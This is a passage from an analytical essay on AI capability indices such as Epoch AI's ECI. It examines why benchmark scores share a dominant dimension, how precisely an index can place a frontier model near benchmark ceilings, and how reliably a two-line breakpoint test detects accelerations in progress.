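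Estimating four abilities requires much more data than estimating one, and only about 6% of the cells in this table contain a score. Repeated runs on the scores alone produced different sets of axes. The runs agreed on the axes after two assumptions were added: experts had to be at least as good as generalists on every ability, and each new release in a model family was expected to improve on its predecessor, unless the scores strongly indicated otherwise. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, which shifted the forecast dates for AI overtaking those groups by months or years.

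When a new model has few scores, its estimated gain comes partly from the assumption about successive releases rather than from its test results. The single-ability ECI makes no such assumption.

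## Explanations for the dominant dimension

Most analyses find one dominant dimension in benchmark scores, but the scores alone don't show where it comes from. A single underlying ability could drive them all. Developers may also be improving many separate skills at the same time, researchers may be comparing old models with new ones, or the benchmarks may all test much the same thing. More than one of these explanations can be true. They differ in what an index would show if a new model improved greatly in only one area.

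### One ability or many skills

Greg Burnham's analysis of Claudiness for Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes a model better at everything. In a contingent world, each skill takes its own data and work. Scores still rise together, because customers want models with many skills and developers pay to improve all of them.

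Both have happened in the history of AI. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, which learned only to predict the next word of loosely filtered web text, overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

The best evidence for a deep world is that results on some tests predict results on quite different ones. Ruan and colleagues used models' results on tests of common sense, arithmetic and programming to predict how well they would unscramble words. Louis Zhu found something similar in *One Capability or Many*, which uses a July 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or require a model to use tools over many steps. These "economic" benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another, and did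 not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

The case for a contingent world rests on developers' spending. Burnham notes that they invest heavily in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries, which would be odd if general improvements were enough to raise performance in every field. He concedes that training on such data might still transfer widely. He also sees weak evidence in Claudiness, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics. A few developers' product lines can't support a much stronger conclusion.

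Burnham doubts that anything in principle prevents developers from covering one task after another with training data, so progress could continue even if the contingent explanation is correct. But developers would have to pay for every improvement, so general progress would last only as long as they kept investing.

### Release date and training compute

Comparing models of different ages makes benchmark scores correlate even if the benchmarks test unrelated skills. Suppose the average score on each of two such benchmarks rises by 14 points a year, and each model deviates from that average randomly and independently on each benchmark, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Newer models will then tend to score higher on both.

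If the models' release dates are spread evenly over T years, the dates have a variance of T²/12. The trend therefore adds 14² × T²/12 to the variance of each test and the same amount to their covariance. The random deviations add 5², or 25, to each variance and nothing to the covariance. The correlation is

r = (14² × T²/12) / (14² × T²/12 + 25).

Over three years, this is 147 / (147 + 25), or 0.85. Over three months, it is 1.02 / (1.02 + 25), or 0.04. The last column of the table shows the results if the skills are linked, so that both tests share half of the variance around the trend.

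| Spread of release dates | Correlation, unrelated skills | Correlation, linked skills |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 6 months | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 years | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 3 years | 0.85 | 0.93 |

With ten unrelated skills of this kind, PC1 would capture 87% of the variance among models from a three-year period, as high as many published shares, but only 14% among models from the same three months. Data from several years can therefore hardly distinguish linked skills from unrelated ones.

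Release date alone does not explain the correlations between real benchmarks. Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and found that release date accounted for between 47% of the variance (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond). If date were the only link between two benchmarks, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with date, which is √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58, for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, and no more than 0.72 for any pair. The actual average was about 0.87, judging by PC1's 90% share. After he subtracted the trend lines, all ten correlations were still positive and averaged 0.71. But subtracting a straight line removes only a steady trend. If reasoning models raised several scores at once in late 2024, part of that shared rise would remain.

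Zhu used more models, and newer ones. His main analysis covered 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Release date explained about half of the variation in the dominant factor. The largest of three extracted factors accounted for 74.5% of their combined variance, and 59.6% after he removed the effect of date. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop is -5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are also compatible with no drop. When he kept only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Parallel analysis supported a single factor before and after he adjusted for date.

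Training compute is harder to study because developers of leading models seldom publish it. Among the 58 models for which Zhu had figures, adjusting for date lowered the largest factor's share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. He suggests that date and compute overlap because later models are also larger. The measure itself may also partly explain the smaller drop, because it describes how unevenly the remaining common variance is divided. An adjustment that shrank all three factors equally would leave it unchanged.

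Kearns knew the number of parameters for all of his open models, and removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation among his tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. He also attributed the disappearance of the dominant factor to model size, but his own comparisons suggest that the cause was converting the raw scores to a scale similar to the logit. The dominant factor, with 72% of the common variance, appeared when he analysed the raw scores. After the conversion, the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14% without model size and 41%, 36% and 14% with it.

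Even a perfect adjustment for release date could not show whether the world is deep or contingent, because either would explain the shared trend. Zhu points out that release date stands in for the newer data, algorithms and training methods that come with newer models, so adjusting for it also removes real progress.

### Similar benchmarks and overlapping skills

The dominant dimension may reflect the choice of tests more than the abilities of the models. Most benchmarks pose written problems that call for reasoning, mathematics or code. If an analysis includes little else, its first component describes performance on that kind of problem and may provide little information about other abilities. The ADeLe Team, a research group that rates test questions on predefined ability scales, criticises Burnham's analysis on these grounds. Zhu's economic benchmarks are some evidence against this explanation,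 because they correlate strongly with academic tests despite their different purpose. But they too consist of tasks that a model can do with text and a computer.

Tests can also require some of the same skills without looking alike. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used this idea to challenge Spearman's general factor. In his sampling theory, each mental test draws on a sample of many small, independent abilities, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 100 such abilities, all equally important, and benchmarks A, B and C use random samples of 81, 64 and 49 of them. A and B will share about 52 abilities, because B uses about 64% of A's 81. Their correlation is the number of shared abilities divided by the square root of 81 × 64, which gives 52/72, or 0.72. By the same calculation, A and C correlate at 0.63 and B and C at 0.56.

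A single factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 can produce exactly the same correlations as a hundred separate abilities, so no analysis of the correlations alone could distinguish the two.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another alternative in 2006, the mutualism model, in which abilities start out independent and help one another grow. In a simplified example, ability x grows from a starting value a to a + 0.5y, and ability y grows from b to b + 0.5x, so x = (a + 0.5b) / 0.75 and y = (b + 0.5a) / 0.75. If a and b are independent and have equal variance, x and y correlate at 0.8, although no third ability influences both. Something similar could happen in a language model that uses its programming skill to check calculations.

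Krakauer uses these theories to separate two meanings of g, the psychologists' symbol for general intelligence. Psychometric g is a statistical summary of the correlations among test scores, while psychological g is a single capacity that causes those correlations. Sampling and mutualism are compatible with psychometric g but do not assume psychological g.

The accounts predict different results when a developer deliberately improves a model's abilities. If a single ability causes the correlations, improving it raises every score. Under sampling, training a few small abilities raises a benchmark score only to the extent that the benchmark draws on them. Under mutualism, improving one ability also improves the abilities it supports, by an amount that depends on how strongly they are connected.

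### Predefined ability scales

Factor analysis can find an ability only if models differ in it. If every model in a table writes grammatical English, their grammar scores hardly vary and no grammar factor appears. The same happens with an ability that all the models lack. The ADeLe Team argues that this makes the method unreliable for AI, because each generation of models changes which abilities vary. Human abilities have a much more stable structure, and psychologists spent decades assembling a diverse set of tests for them. The team says earlier studies disagree on the number of factors mainly because the models changed and the sets of benchmarks were narrow.

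It makes a similar objection to the ECI, whose values shift when Epoch AI adds models or benchmarks.

ADeLe avoids this dependence by defining the abilities in advance. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote rubrics for 18 scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Each rubric describes levels from 0, where a question doesn't require the ability, to 5 and above. In one classic puzzle, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the test-taker must work out where the owner will look for it. The puzzle may require level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

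A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 models and estimated each model's abilities from how its success rate fell as the questions' rated level rose. A model's profile therefore doesn't depend on the other models in the study, and the scales have no upper limit.

The profiles also allow predictions about individual questions. A model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities should fail a question that requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, because it falls short on the second ability. Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on the rated questions and applied it to tasks outside its training data. When comparing a question a model solved with one it failed, the predictor gave the solved question a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

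Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Models that reason at length did better on quantitative and logical reasoning, on abstraction and, to the researchers' surprise, on understanding other minds. If this pattern holds generally, developers have at least two separate ways to improve a model. That would be hard to reconcile with a purely deep world.

Language models are known to be uneven, with brilliant results on some tasks and failures on easy ones. This is compatible with the claim that they have only one to three underlying abilities, although the ADeLe Team also sees a contradiction there. Suppose every model is far better at recalling facts than at visual puzzles, and newer models are better at both. Each model is uneven compared with people, yet a single number describes how the models differ from one another.

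Predefined scales also have drawbacks. ADeLe needs a rating for every question and results for individual questions, while Ho and colleagues needed neither. It covered only 15 models, the newest from around the start of 2025, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since. Someone also has to choose the scales, though the team argues that the initial choice matters little if researchers then check which scales predict results.

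How much a single number misses may depend on what it is used to predict. Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. Three factors did better than the average with linear prediction methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. Extra dimensions therefore added little to predictions of a benchmark's total score. They may matter more for predicting performance on individual questions, as ADeLe does.

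### Whether the ability has to exist

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluation does not need to assume an underlying ability. They propose judging a model by its generality, which is its average performance over a wide range of tasks. Formally, this is the expected value of f_M(t), the performance of model M on task t, when t is drawn from a distribution Q of tasks. They reject realism, which adds a hidden property I(M) that produces the performance on every task.

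Dhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with three engineers who each build a robot for handball, badminton and polo. The generality engineer optimises average performance across all three games and succeeds. The stability engineer assumes that a fixed set of tasks is enough, optimises for handball and badminton, and builds a robot that fails at polo. The realism engineer looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind all three, but no finite set of numbers can capture the games' conflicting requirements. They conclude that a developer can pursue breadth without assuming a hidden ability. They add that if overlapping task demands can explain why scores correlate, Occam's razor favours leaving intelligence out of the explanation.

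The thought experiment assumes much of what it should prove, because it stipulates that the realism engineer fails. Whether a few numbers can summarise real models is an empirical question, and one number often captures half or more of the variance in their scores. Dhar and colleagues do present some data showing different trends across models on the ARC-AGI puzzles and on LMArena, a ranking based on people's preferences between answers. This is evidence that one number doesn't capture everything, but it could still capture a lot.

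They also say that the concept of intelligence complicates evaluation without practical gains. But a latent variable is useful in an index because it makes models comparable even if they were given different tests. An analyst can use one without believing that it corresponds to anything inside a model. Measuring generality instead also requires someone to decide which tasks belong in Q.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

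Correlations among models released close together would show how much of the dominant dimension is due to release date. The seven models from April to September 2024 that Krakauer grouped together had an average correlation of 0.73 across four benchmarks, far above the 0.14 for unrelated skills in the six-month row of the table. The comparison is rough because his benchmarks rose at different rates from the invented ones in the table. His four models from after September 2024 averaged only 0.43.

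Groups this small can't settle the question. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.52 has a 95% interval from about -0.16 to 0.87. With 30 models, the interval is about 0.20 to 0.74, which would at least exclude the 0.04 expected for unrelated skills within a three-month release window. Zhu recommends that buyers compare models from the same release window, but his own analysis adjusted for date across the whole leaderboard.

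A strong correlation among models released within the same window of time would show that general progress over time doesn't fully explain why the scores are linked. It would fit a deep world, but it would also fit a contingent one, because at any given time some developers have more resources than others to improve every skill.

Narrow training is a more direct test of the two worlds. If a developer trained a model only on mathematics and its scores in law and programming also rose, that would be evidence for a deep world. Comparing commercial models is a poor substitute because they differ in many ways at once. Anthropic has focused on coding without achieving exceptional results in mathematics, which suggests limited transfer. Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models are better at understanding other minds, which suggests that some transfer occurs.

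Burnham proposes checking whether scores follow the general dimension on a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data. Outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. ADeLe's rating of how unusual a question is might help, because it doesn't require access to the training data. Exceptions could also look more common than they are, because benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention.

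Haznitrama and colleagues used an image version of Raven's matrices that comes close to such a test, and models' scores on it were almost unrelated to their scores on the standard benchmarks. But they tested only ten models, and weak vision could explain the result just as well as a separate reasoning ability.

### Consequences for an index

In a deep world, a model that is far ahead on a few well-made benchmarks is also far ahead on the rest, and probably on untested tasks. Adding benchmarks makes the index more precise but doesn't change what it measures.

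If the dominant dimension is contingent, one skill can improve sharply without the others. Suppose an index gives equal weight to 40 benchmarks, eight of which test coding, and a new model is 20 points above the trend on coding and on trend elsewhere. The index will be 4 points above the trend, which is less than four months of progress at 14 points a year. A model 4 points above the trend on every benchmark would get the same score. If only the coding results are available when the model comes out, the index will start 20 points above the trend and then fall as other results arrive. The trend could also slow if investment slowed, or if developers turned to skills that the index doesn't cover.

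If the correlations come mainly from release date and compute, past scores are a poor basis for predicting the abilities of a model that departs from the trend, because the earlier models all followed it. A high score in one field would be weak evidence of the model's untested skills, even though scores in different fields had been correlated for years.

If the benchmarks are too alike, the index measures written reasoning, mathematics and code. A sudden gain in visual reasoning would hardly affect it.

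## How precisely an index can place a model far ahead of the rest

An index could misjudge the size of a new model's lead even if one ability determined every score, so that a lead on a few benchmarks extended to all the others. The strongest model at any given time is the hardest to measure because it answers most questions on most benchmarks correctly, so nearly all the information about its strength comes from its few mistakes. The benchmarks that are still hard for it are usually new, and few other models have scores on them.

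### Sampling error near the ceiling

A benchmark is a sample of questions, and a model would score slightly differently on another sample of the same kind. If a model has a probability p of answering each of n questions correctly, chance typically moves its score by √(p(1 - p) / n), the standard error. Dividing this by the rate at which the expected score rises with capability gives the error in capability. On the ECI's logistic curve, that rate is α p(1 - p), where α is the benchmark's slope, so the standard error of the capability estimate is

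√(p(1 - p) / n) / (α p(1 - p)) = 1 / (α √(n p(1 - p))).

On a benchmark with 100 questions and a slope of 2 per capability unit, close to WeirdML's, a score of 50% determines capability to within 1 / (2 × √25), or 0.1 units. A score of 97% determines it only to within 1 / (2 × √2.91), or 0.29 units. The last column of the table uses Ho and colleagues' estimate of frontier progress, 0.55 units a year.

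| Score | Capability above the benchmark's difficulty | Standard error in units | Standard error in ECI points | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.10 | 2.4 | 2 months |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.13 | 3.0 | 3 months |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.17 | 4.0 | 4 months |
| 97% | 1.74 | 0.29 | 7.0 | 6 months |
| 99% | 2.30 | 0.50 | 12.0 | 11 months |

In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten strongest models were all within about 0.2 units of one another, so a benchmark on which they scored 97% could hardly have ranked them. A benchmark would need about 860 questions to reduce the error at a score of 97% to 0.1 units.

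The error is also lopsided. On a 100-question benchmark, one more correct answer raises the estimate by 0.02 units for a model with 50 correct answers, but by 0.21 for a model with 97. A perfect score gives an infinite estimate, yet a model that gets each question right 97% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score. A perfect score therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the model is at least 1.7 units above the benchmark's difficulty, but it sets no upper limit on the model's capability.

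*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Epoch AI's public code to estimate the precision of real benchmarks. It divides the typical gap between actual and predicted scores by the steepness of the benchmark's curve. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest set of FrontierMath problems, would imply an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would imply 176, give or take 4.

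The fivefold increase depends on the assumption that scores scatter equally at every level, but according to the post, real scores vary less near 0% and 100%. Epoch AI's current method uses a noise formula that shrinks the scatter near both ends, which would make the error at 95% about 1.7 points instead of 4. Neither figure includes uncertainty about the benchmark's difficulty and slope, which can be large for a new benchmark.

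### Wrong answer keys

Adding questions reduces sampling error but not the error caused by wrong official answers. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong and that models never give those wrong answers. A model that answers every question correctly will then score 95%. With a slope of 2, the formula converts 95% to a capability 1.47 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and no model can get a higher value.

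| True capability above the benchmark's difficulty | Score with correct keys | Score with 5% wrong keys | Capability implied by that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 47.5% | -0.05 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 83.7% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 93.3% | 1.32 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 94.8% | 1.45 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 94.97% | 1.47 |

The models in the third and last rows are 2 units apart, which is more than three and a half years of progress, but their scores imply a difference of 0.15 units, or about three months.

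An analyst who knows a benchmark's error rate can correct for it. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index rescales scores on such benchmarks so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. The original version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% in Tier 4. A model that solved every valid problem in Tiers 1 to 3 would have scored 57%. Without rescaling, that would look like the score of a model whose ability was barely above the benchmark's difficulty.

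The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the error rate, and small mistakes in that estimate matter most for the highest scores. In the invented benchmark, an analyst who believes that 3% of the keys are wrong will correct the flawless model's score from 95% to 97.9%, which puts it 1.9 units above the difficulty. An analyst who believes that 6% are wrong will get a corrected score above 100%. If that analyst then caps the score at 99.9%, as Epoch AI does before fitting, the model is 3.5 units above the difficulty, and the two estimates differ by nearly three years of progress.

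### Too few hard benchmarks

By September 2026, the index drew on 59 benchmarks and covered 264 models. Scores for fourteen of the benchmarks come from developers' own reports, and most of these are old tests such as GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which provide almost no information about a frontier model. Anthropic had the same problem with its version of the index. According to an online summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, most of the benchmarks were below the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which made the model's index value more uncertain.

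The shortage of hard benchmarks can also leave a model without an ECI, because Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The expected score reaches 90% when a model's capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty by 2.2 / α. ARC-AGI therefore stops counting towards the four at an ECI of about 156, and WeirdML, which is equally difficult but has a shallower slope, at about 173. A model at 200 would need four benchmarks that were still hard for it, for example with slopes of 0.2 and difficulties of at least 189. A new model that was far ahead of the rest could therefore score above 90% on all but three of its benchmarks and have no ECI until someone tested it on harder ones.

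Harder benchmarks bring a different error, because their estimated difficulty is uncertain and, as Ho and colleagues warn, probably too high. Any error in a benchmark's difficulty carries over to the estimated capability of the first model that does well on it. For example, if two models with capabilities of 1.5 and 2 score 5% and 12% on a new benchmark, the formula gives it a difficulty of 3.05. If the stronger model had scored 10%, the difficulty would have been 3.47.

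A later model that scored 50% would have an estimated capability equal to whichever difficulty the analyst had estimated. A difference of two percentage points in an older model's score would move the new model's estimate by 0.42 units, or about nine months of progress. In a real fit, the new model's other scores would reduce this shift, but by less if most of them were near 100%.

Ho and colleagues showed some of this uncertainty with error bars. They moved one capability or difficulty at a time and recorded how far it could go before the overall fit became 5% worse. The bars were much longer for the hardest benchmarks. The 5% threshold is a convention, so the bars don't correspond to a stated probability, unlike the intervals that Epoch AI now publishes.

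### The penalty on large values

The older, least-squares version of the index included a small penalty on large capability values. Judging from the formula, this penalty seems to have lowered the values of models that saturated their benchmarks, though Epoch AI has not reported this. One could check this by applying Epoch AI's published penalty to a table the size of Ho and colleagues'.

Suppose a model has only one score, 100% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. With the penalty, the best-fitting capability is about 3.8. If the model has perfect scores on ten such benchmarks, the best fit rises to about 4.3. The scores show only that the model's capability is well above the benchmarks' difficulty, and how far above it the estimate falls depends on the size of the penalty.

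For a model with a score of 50%, the same penalty moves the estimate by only 0.003 units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay critical of the index, likewise describes the penalty as probably too mild to matter much. The penalty does matter for a model with hardly any informative scores, which is the relevant case for a large jump.

The current Bayesian index has no penalty that pulls extreme capability estimates down, because it starts by treating every capability within a range as equally likely. The mathematics and software engineering versions still re-estimate capabilities with the older method, which has this penalty, so they could understate the capability of a model that solved almost every problem in the field.

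### Changes after release

Selective reporting by developers matters most on the day of release, before independent results arrive. For a rough estimate of the initial bias, suppose that ten benchmarks imply ECI values scattered in a bell curve around a model's true value, with a standard deviation of 5 points. On a benchmark like WeirdML, that is about equivalent to a typical prediction error of 10 percentage points. If the developer publishes only the best five results, their average will be nearly 4 points too high. The model will look about three months more advanced than it is, and its value will drift down as the other five results arrive.

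Keeping only a model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort adds another bias. If four settings were equally good, picking the highest of the four scores would raise the result by about one standard deviation of the random noise, on average. This slightly favors models tested in many settings, as the newest ones tend to be, over models tested once.

A model's index value depends on the mix of benchmarks, even when every score is accurate. Lee's values for GPT-6 Astra in mathematics and software engineering are six points apart, or about five months of progress. A new frontier model's value can therefore move by a few points depending on which kind of benchmark result is available first.

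Later refits can also change the measured gap between two models. In an early edition of its index, Epoch AI scored o3 at 144.3, 5.7 points behind GPT-5. A year later, in the September 2026 edition, o3 scored 147.1 and the gap was 2.9 points, about half as large. Some of the change may come from the method, because the early edition listed each reasoning setting separately, while the later one combines a model's best scores.

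Published intervals cover some of these errors but not all. Claude Fable 5's interval was 6.5 points wide in September 2026. That is not much less than the average gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, which have led by 8 points since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. An interval calculated from the scores reflects how much they differ, so it can't account for a bias that most of them share, such as a developer's habit of publishing only good results.

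### A ten-year jump in index points

These errors amount to months of progress, or at worst a few years. In its study of past technologies, AI Impacts looked for jumps worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years and large if it is worth at least 100, after subtracting the time that actually passed. For example, if a quantity was 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year until then and is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is worth 95 years.

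The ECI of the best models has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year, so a jump equal to ten years of progress would put a model 140 to 150 points above the trend. The ECI rose about 40 points in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI, which is about 48 points above GPT-4. A ten-year jump from that record would bring the ECI above 310.

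The usual ways of interpreting the index stop making sense at a distance of 140 points. If 5 points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, 140 points are 28 doublings, which would multiply GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes by about 270 million, to roughly 70,000 years. On WeirdML, which has an unusually wide range, 140 points would take a model from a score of 50% to about one failure in 73,000 attempts.

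No existing benchmark could measure a model far ahead of the rest. FrontierMath Tier 4 is among the hardest in the index, and the two figures from the LessWrong post imply that its slope is about 0.2. A perfect score on a 100-question benchmark with that difficulty and slope would show with 95% confidence only that a model's ECI was at least 179, five points above Claude Fable 5.2. The index has no maximum in principle, but it could give only a lower bound for such a model.

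Writing harder benchmarks after the new model appears would not by itself show how far ahead it is. Suppose all the older models score 0% on a new benchmark and the new model scores 60%. A steep benchmark just above the older models' level would produce these results, and so would a shallow one far above it. To tell which kind of benchmark it is, someone would have to test models of intermediate capability, such as smaller versions of the new model or checkpoints saved during its training. The developer might have these, but outsiders probably would not.

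A jump of ten years' progress is a very demanding threshold for a field that changes as fast as AI. AI Impacts found no jump that large in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet, a neural network that transformed the field, won the main competition in 2012. Of the 38 trends it studied, 18 had no jump of ten years or more, even though it chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

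A jump of one year's progress, or about 14 points, is a more realistic test for the ECI. It is about twice the width of Claude Fable 5's interval, so the index could detect it if at least a few benchmarks were still hard for the new model. But a jump from 174 would end at 188, which is higher than a perfect score on the benchmark just described could confirm. The index could therefore show that the model was above the trend before it could measure how far above.

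Historical ship sizes show how much a measured lead can depend on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. AI Impacts found eleven jumps of 10 to 100 years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships when it treated progress as linear or exponential, and none when it fitted a hyperbola. The *Great Eastern*, a civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The ECI's record covers less than four years, which is too short to show which shape its trend will follow over ten years.

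### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Measuring a jump in points assumes that a point means the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear and treats a change in the slope of scores over time as a sign of faster or slower progress, though it warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. But the equal steps follow from the choice of a logistic curve, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the method assumes this same curve, shifted or stretched, for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the scores would show which of two models was stronger but not by how much. Researchers who link school tests for different ages face the same problem, and children's progress can appear to speed up or slow down depending on the method.

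According to the essay, another curve would leave the broad picture much the same, since the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with the models' plain rank order. This is less reassuring for the newest model, because the curves differ most in where they place a model that has nearly saturated its benchmarks. If the distance between scores of 50% and 73% on one benchmark counts as one step, a model scoring 97% is 3.5 steps above the benchmark's difficulty on the logistic curve, 3.1 on a curve based on the normal distribution, and 2.0 on the clipped straight line that fitted Ho and colleagues' data equally well. For a model scoring 99.9%, the three curves give 6.9, 5.0 and 2.2 steps.

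Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress avoids part of this dispute, because the unit then comes from the earlier models. If a new model matches the level the trend would have reached a year later, it is a year ahead on any scale. But nobody has observed that later level, so the analyst has to extend the trend. The estimate can then still depend on the scale, because a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another.

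## Tests for a change in the rate of progress

A single model can reveal a jump if it lies far enough above the trend. An acceleration changes the slope of the trend, so an analyst needs enough models from before the change to know the old slope and several from after it to see the new one. Ho and colleagues designed a test for accelerations in their capability estimates. They tried it first on simulated data, where they knew whether an acceleration had happened, and then on real scores.

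### Fitting two lines

The test uses only frontier models. It fits one straight line up to a breakpoint and another after it. If the lines meet at the breakpoint, capability at time t is

C(t) = a + b t + c · max(0, t - τ).

Here τ is the date of the breakpoint, b is the slope before it and b + c is the slope after it. The fitting procedure tries many dates for τ and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared errors. The test flags an acceleration if the slope ratio, (b + c) / b, exceeds a threshold, which Ho and colleagues set at 2 for the real data.

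The test correctly places the break at year 3 and estimates a ratio of 2 between the later and earlier rates for the hypothetical index that gains 10 points a year until year 3 and 20 a year after that. It does worse when the index instead jumps by an extra 20 points in year 3 and then returns to gaining 10 a year.

| Readings available | Best-fitting slopes | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 3 | 10, then 30 or more | 3 or more |
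| Years 0 to 4 | About 10, then about 20 | About 2 |
| Years 0 to 6 | 16, then 10 | 0.6 |

Two lines that meet cannot represent a sudden jump, so the fit turns the jump into a steep slope. A test run just after the jump indicates an acceleration, and one run three years later indicates a slowdown, even though the true rate was 10 points a year apart from the jump.

### Simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues simulated about 600 models, or about 60 a year, with random release dates over a period such as 2020 to 2030. The models' capability rose at a constant rate until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and several times faster after that. Each model deviated randomly from this trend, with a standard deviation of, for example, 0.05 units (about 1.2 ECI points). The difficulty of 30 simulated benchmarks rose at the original rate throughout.

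The researchers then scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and dropped any score below 5% or above 95%. They fitted the index to the remaining scores as if they were real and applied the two-line test. In one run, the rate of progress doubled in 2027, and the test flagged the change about three months later. With moderate noise, the test generally flagged a doubling after two to three months.

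Noise had the largest effect on this delay. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. A simple formula gives nearly the same number. Suppose the old trend is known exactly, r models come out each year, and each deviates from the trend with a standard deviation of σ. After W years, the typical error in the estimate of the new slope is

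σ √3 / (√r · W^1.5).

The error shrinks faster than W grows because a longer period contains more models, spread over more time. To keep the error constant when σ rises, W must rise in proportion to σ^(2/3), so eight times as much noise requires a period four times as long.

The formula also implies that the test should detect an eightfold acceleration about 3.7 times sooner than a doubling, because it adds seven times as much slope and 7^(2/3) is about 3.7. But the size of the acceleration made little difference in the simulations, which Ho and colleagues call surprising. Something other than noise, perhaps the spacing of their checks, may have set a minimum delay before detection.

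The paper's main text and appendix disagree on some settings. In the main text, detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only 25% did. The appendix gives 10% instead of 25%. It also lists accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times, while the main text lists 2, 4 and 8. By the formula above, detection should be about 37% faster with all models accelerating than with 25%, and 54% faster than with 10%. The reported 27% is closer to 37%, so the 25% setting is probably right.

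### What a flag is worth

Ho and colleagues also ran the test on simulated data without any acceleration. It still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, with false-positive rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. This happens partly because the test searches the whole record for the breakpoint where two lines fit best. In a steady but noisy series, that is usually a point where random variation looks like a change in slope.

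The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common accelerations are. Suppose that a real acceleration occurs in 10% of the windows an analyst examines and that the test catches 90% of these accelerations. The table shows the average result for 1,000 windows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 windows with an acceleration | 90 | 10 |
| 900 windows without one | 342 | 558 |

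Only 90 of the 432 flagged windows contain an acceleration, or about one in five. That share would be 42% if the false-positive rate were 14%, and 16% if it were 54%. The absence of a flag is more informative, because only 10 of the 568 unflagged windows contain an acceleration.

If accelerations occurred in half of all windows, 70% of flags would be correct. In general, a flag multiplies the odds of an acceleration by 0.90 / 0.38, or about 2.4. A flag is useful evidence but not conclusive on its own, so Ho and colleagues recommend the test as a monitoring tool for deciding when to look for other evidence.

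### How the simulations differ from real data

The test would probably be slower and less accurate on real data. The simulated scores come from the same formula that the index fits to them, with one capability per model and a logistic curve for every benchmark. The simulation leaves out models that are unusually good at one skill, such as coding, and developers that withhold bad results. The paper describes adding random noise to the capabilities and difficulties but not to the scores, whereas the index typically misses real scores by about 10 percentage points.

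The simulated benchmarks are also better matched to new models than real ones are. The newest benchmark's difficulty is always about half a capability unit above the trend for new models, which is 11 months of progress at 0.55 units a year. If the benchmark's slope is 1, a typical new model scores 38% on it. Real benchmarks are released less regularly, and the best models already score near the maximum on many of them.

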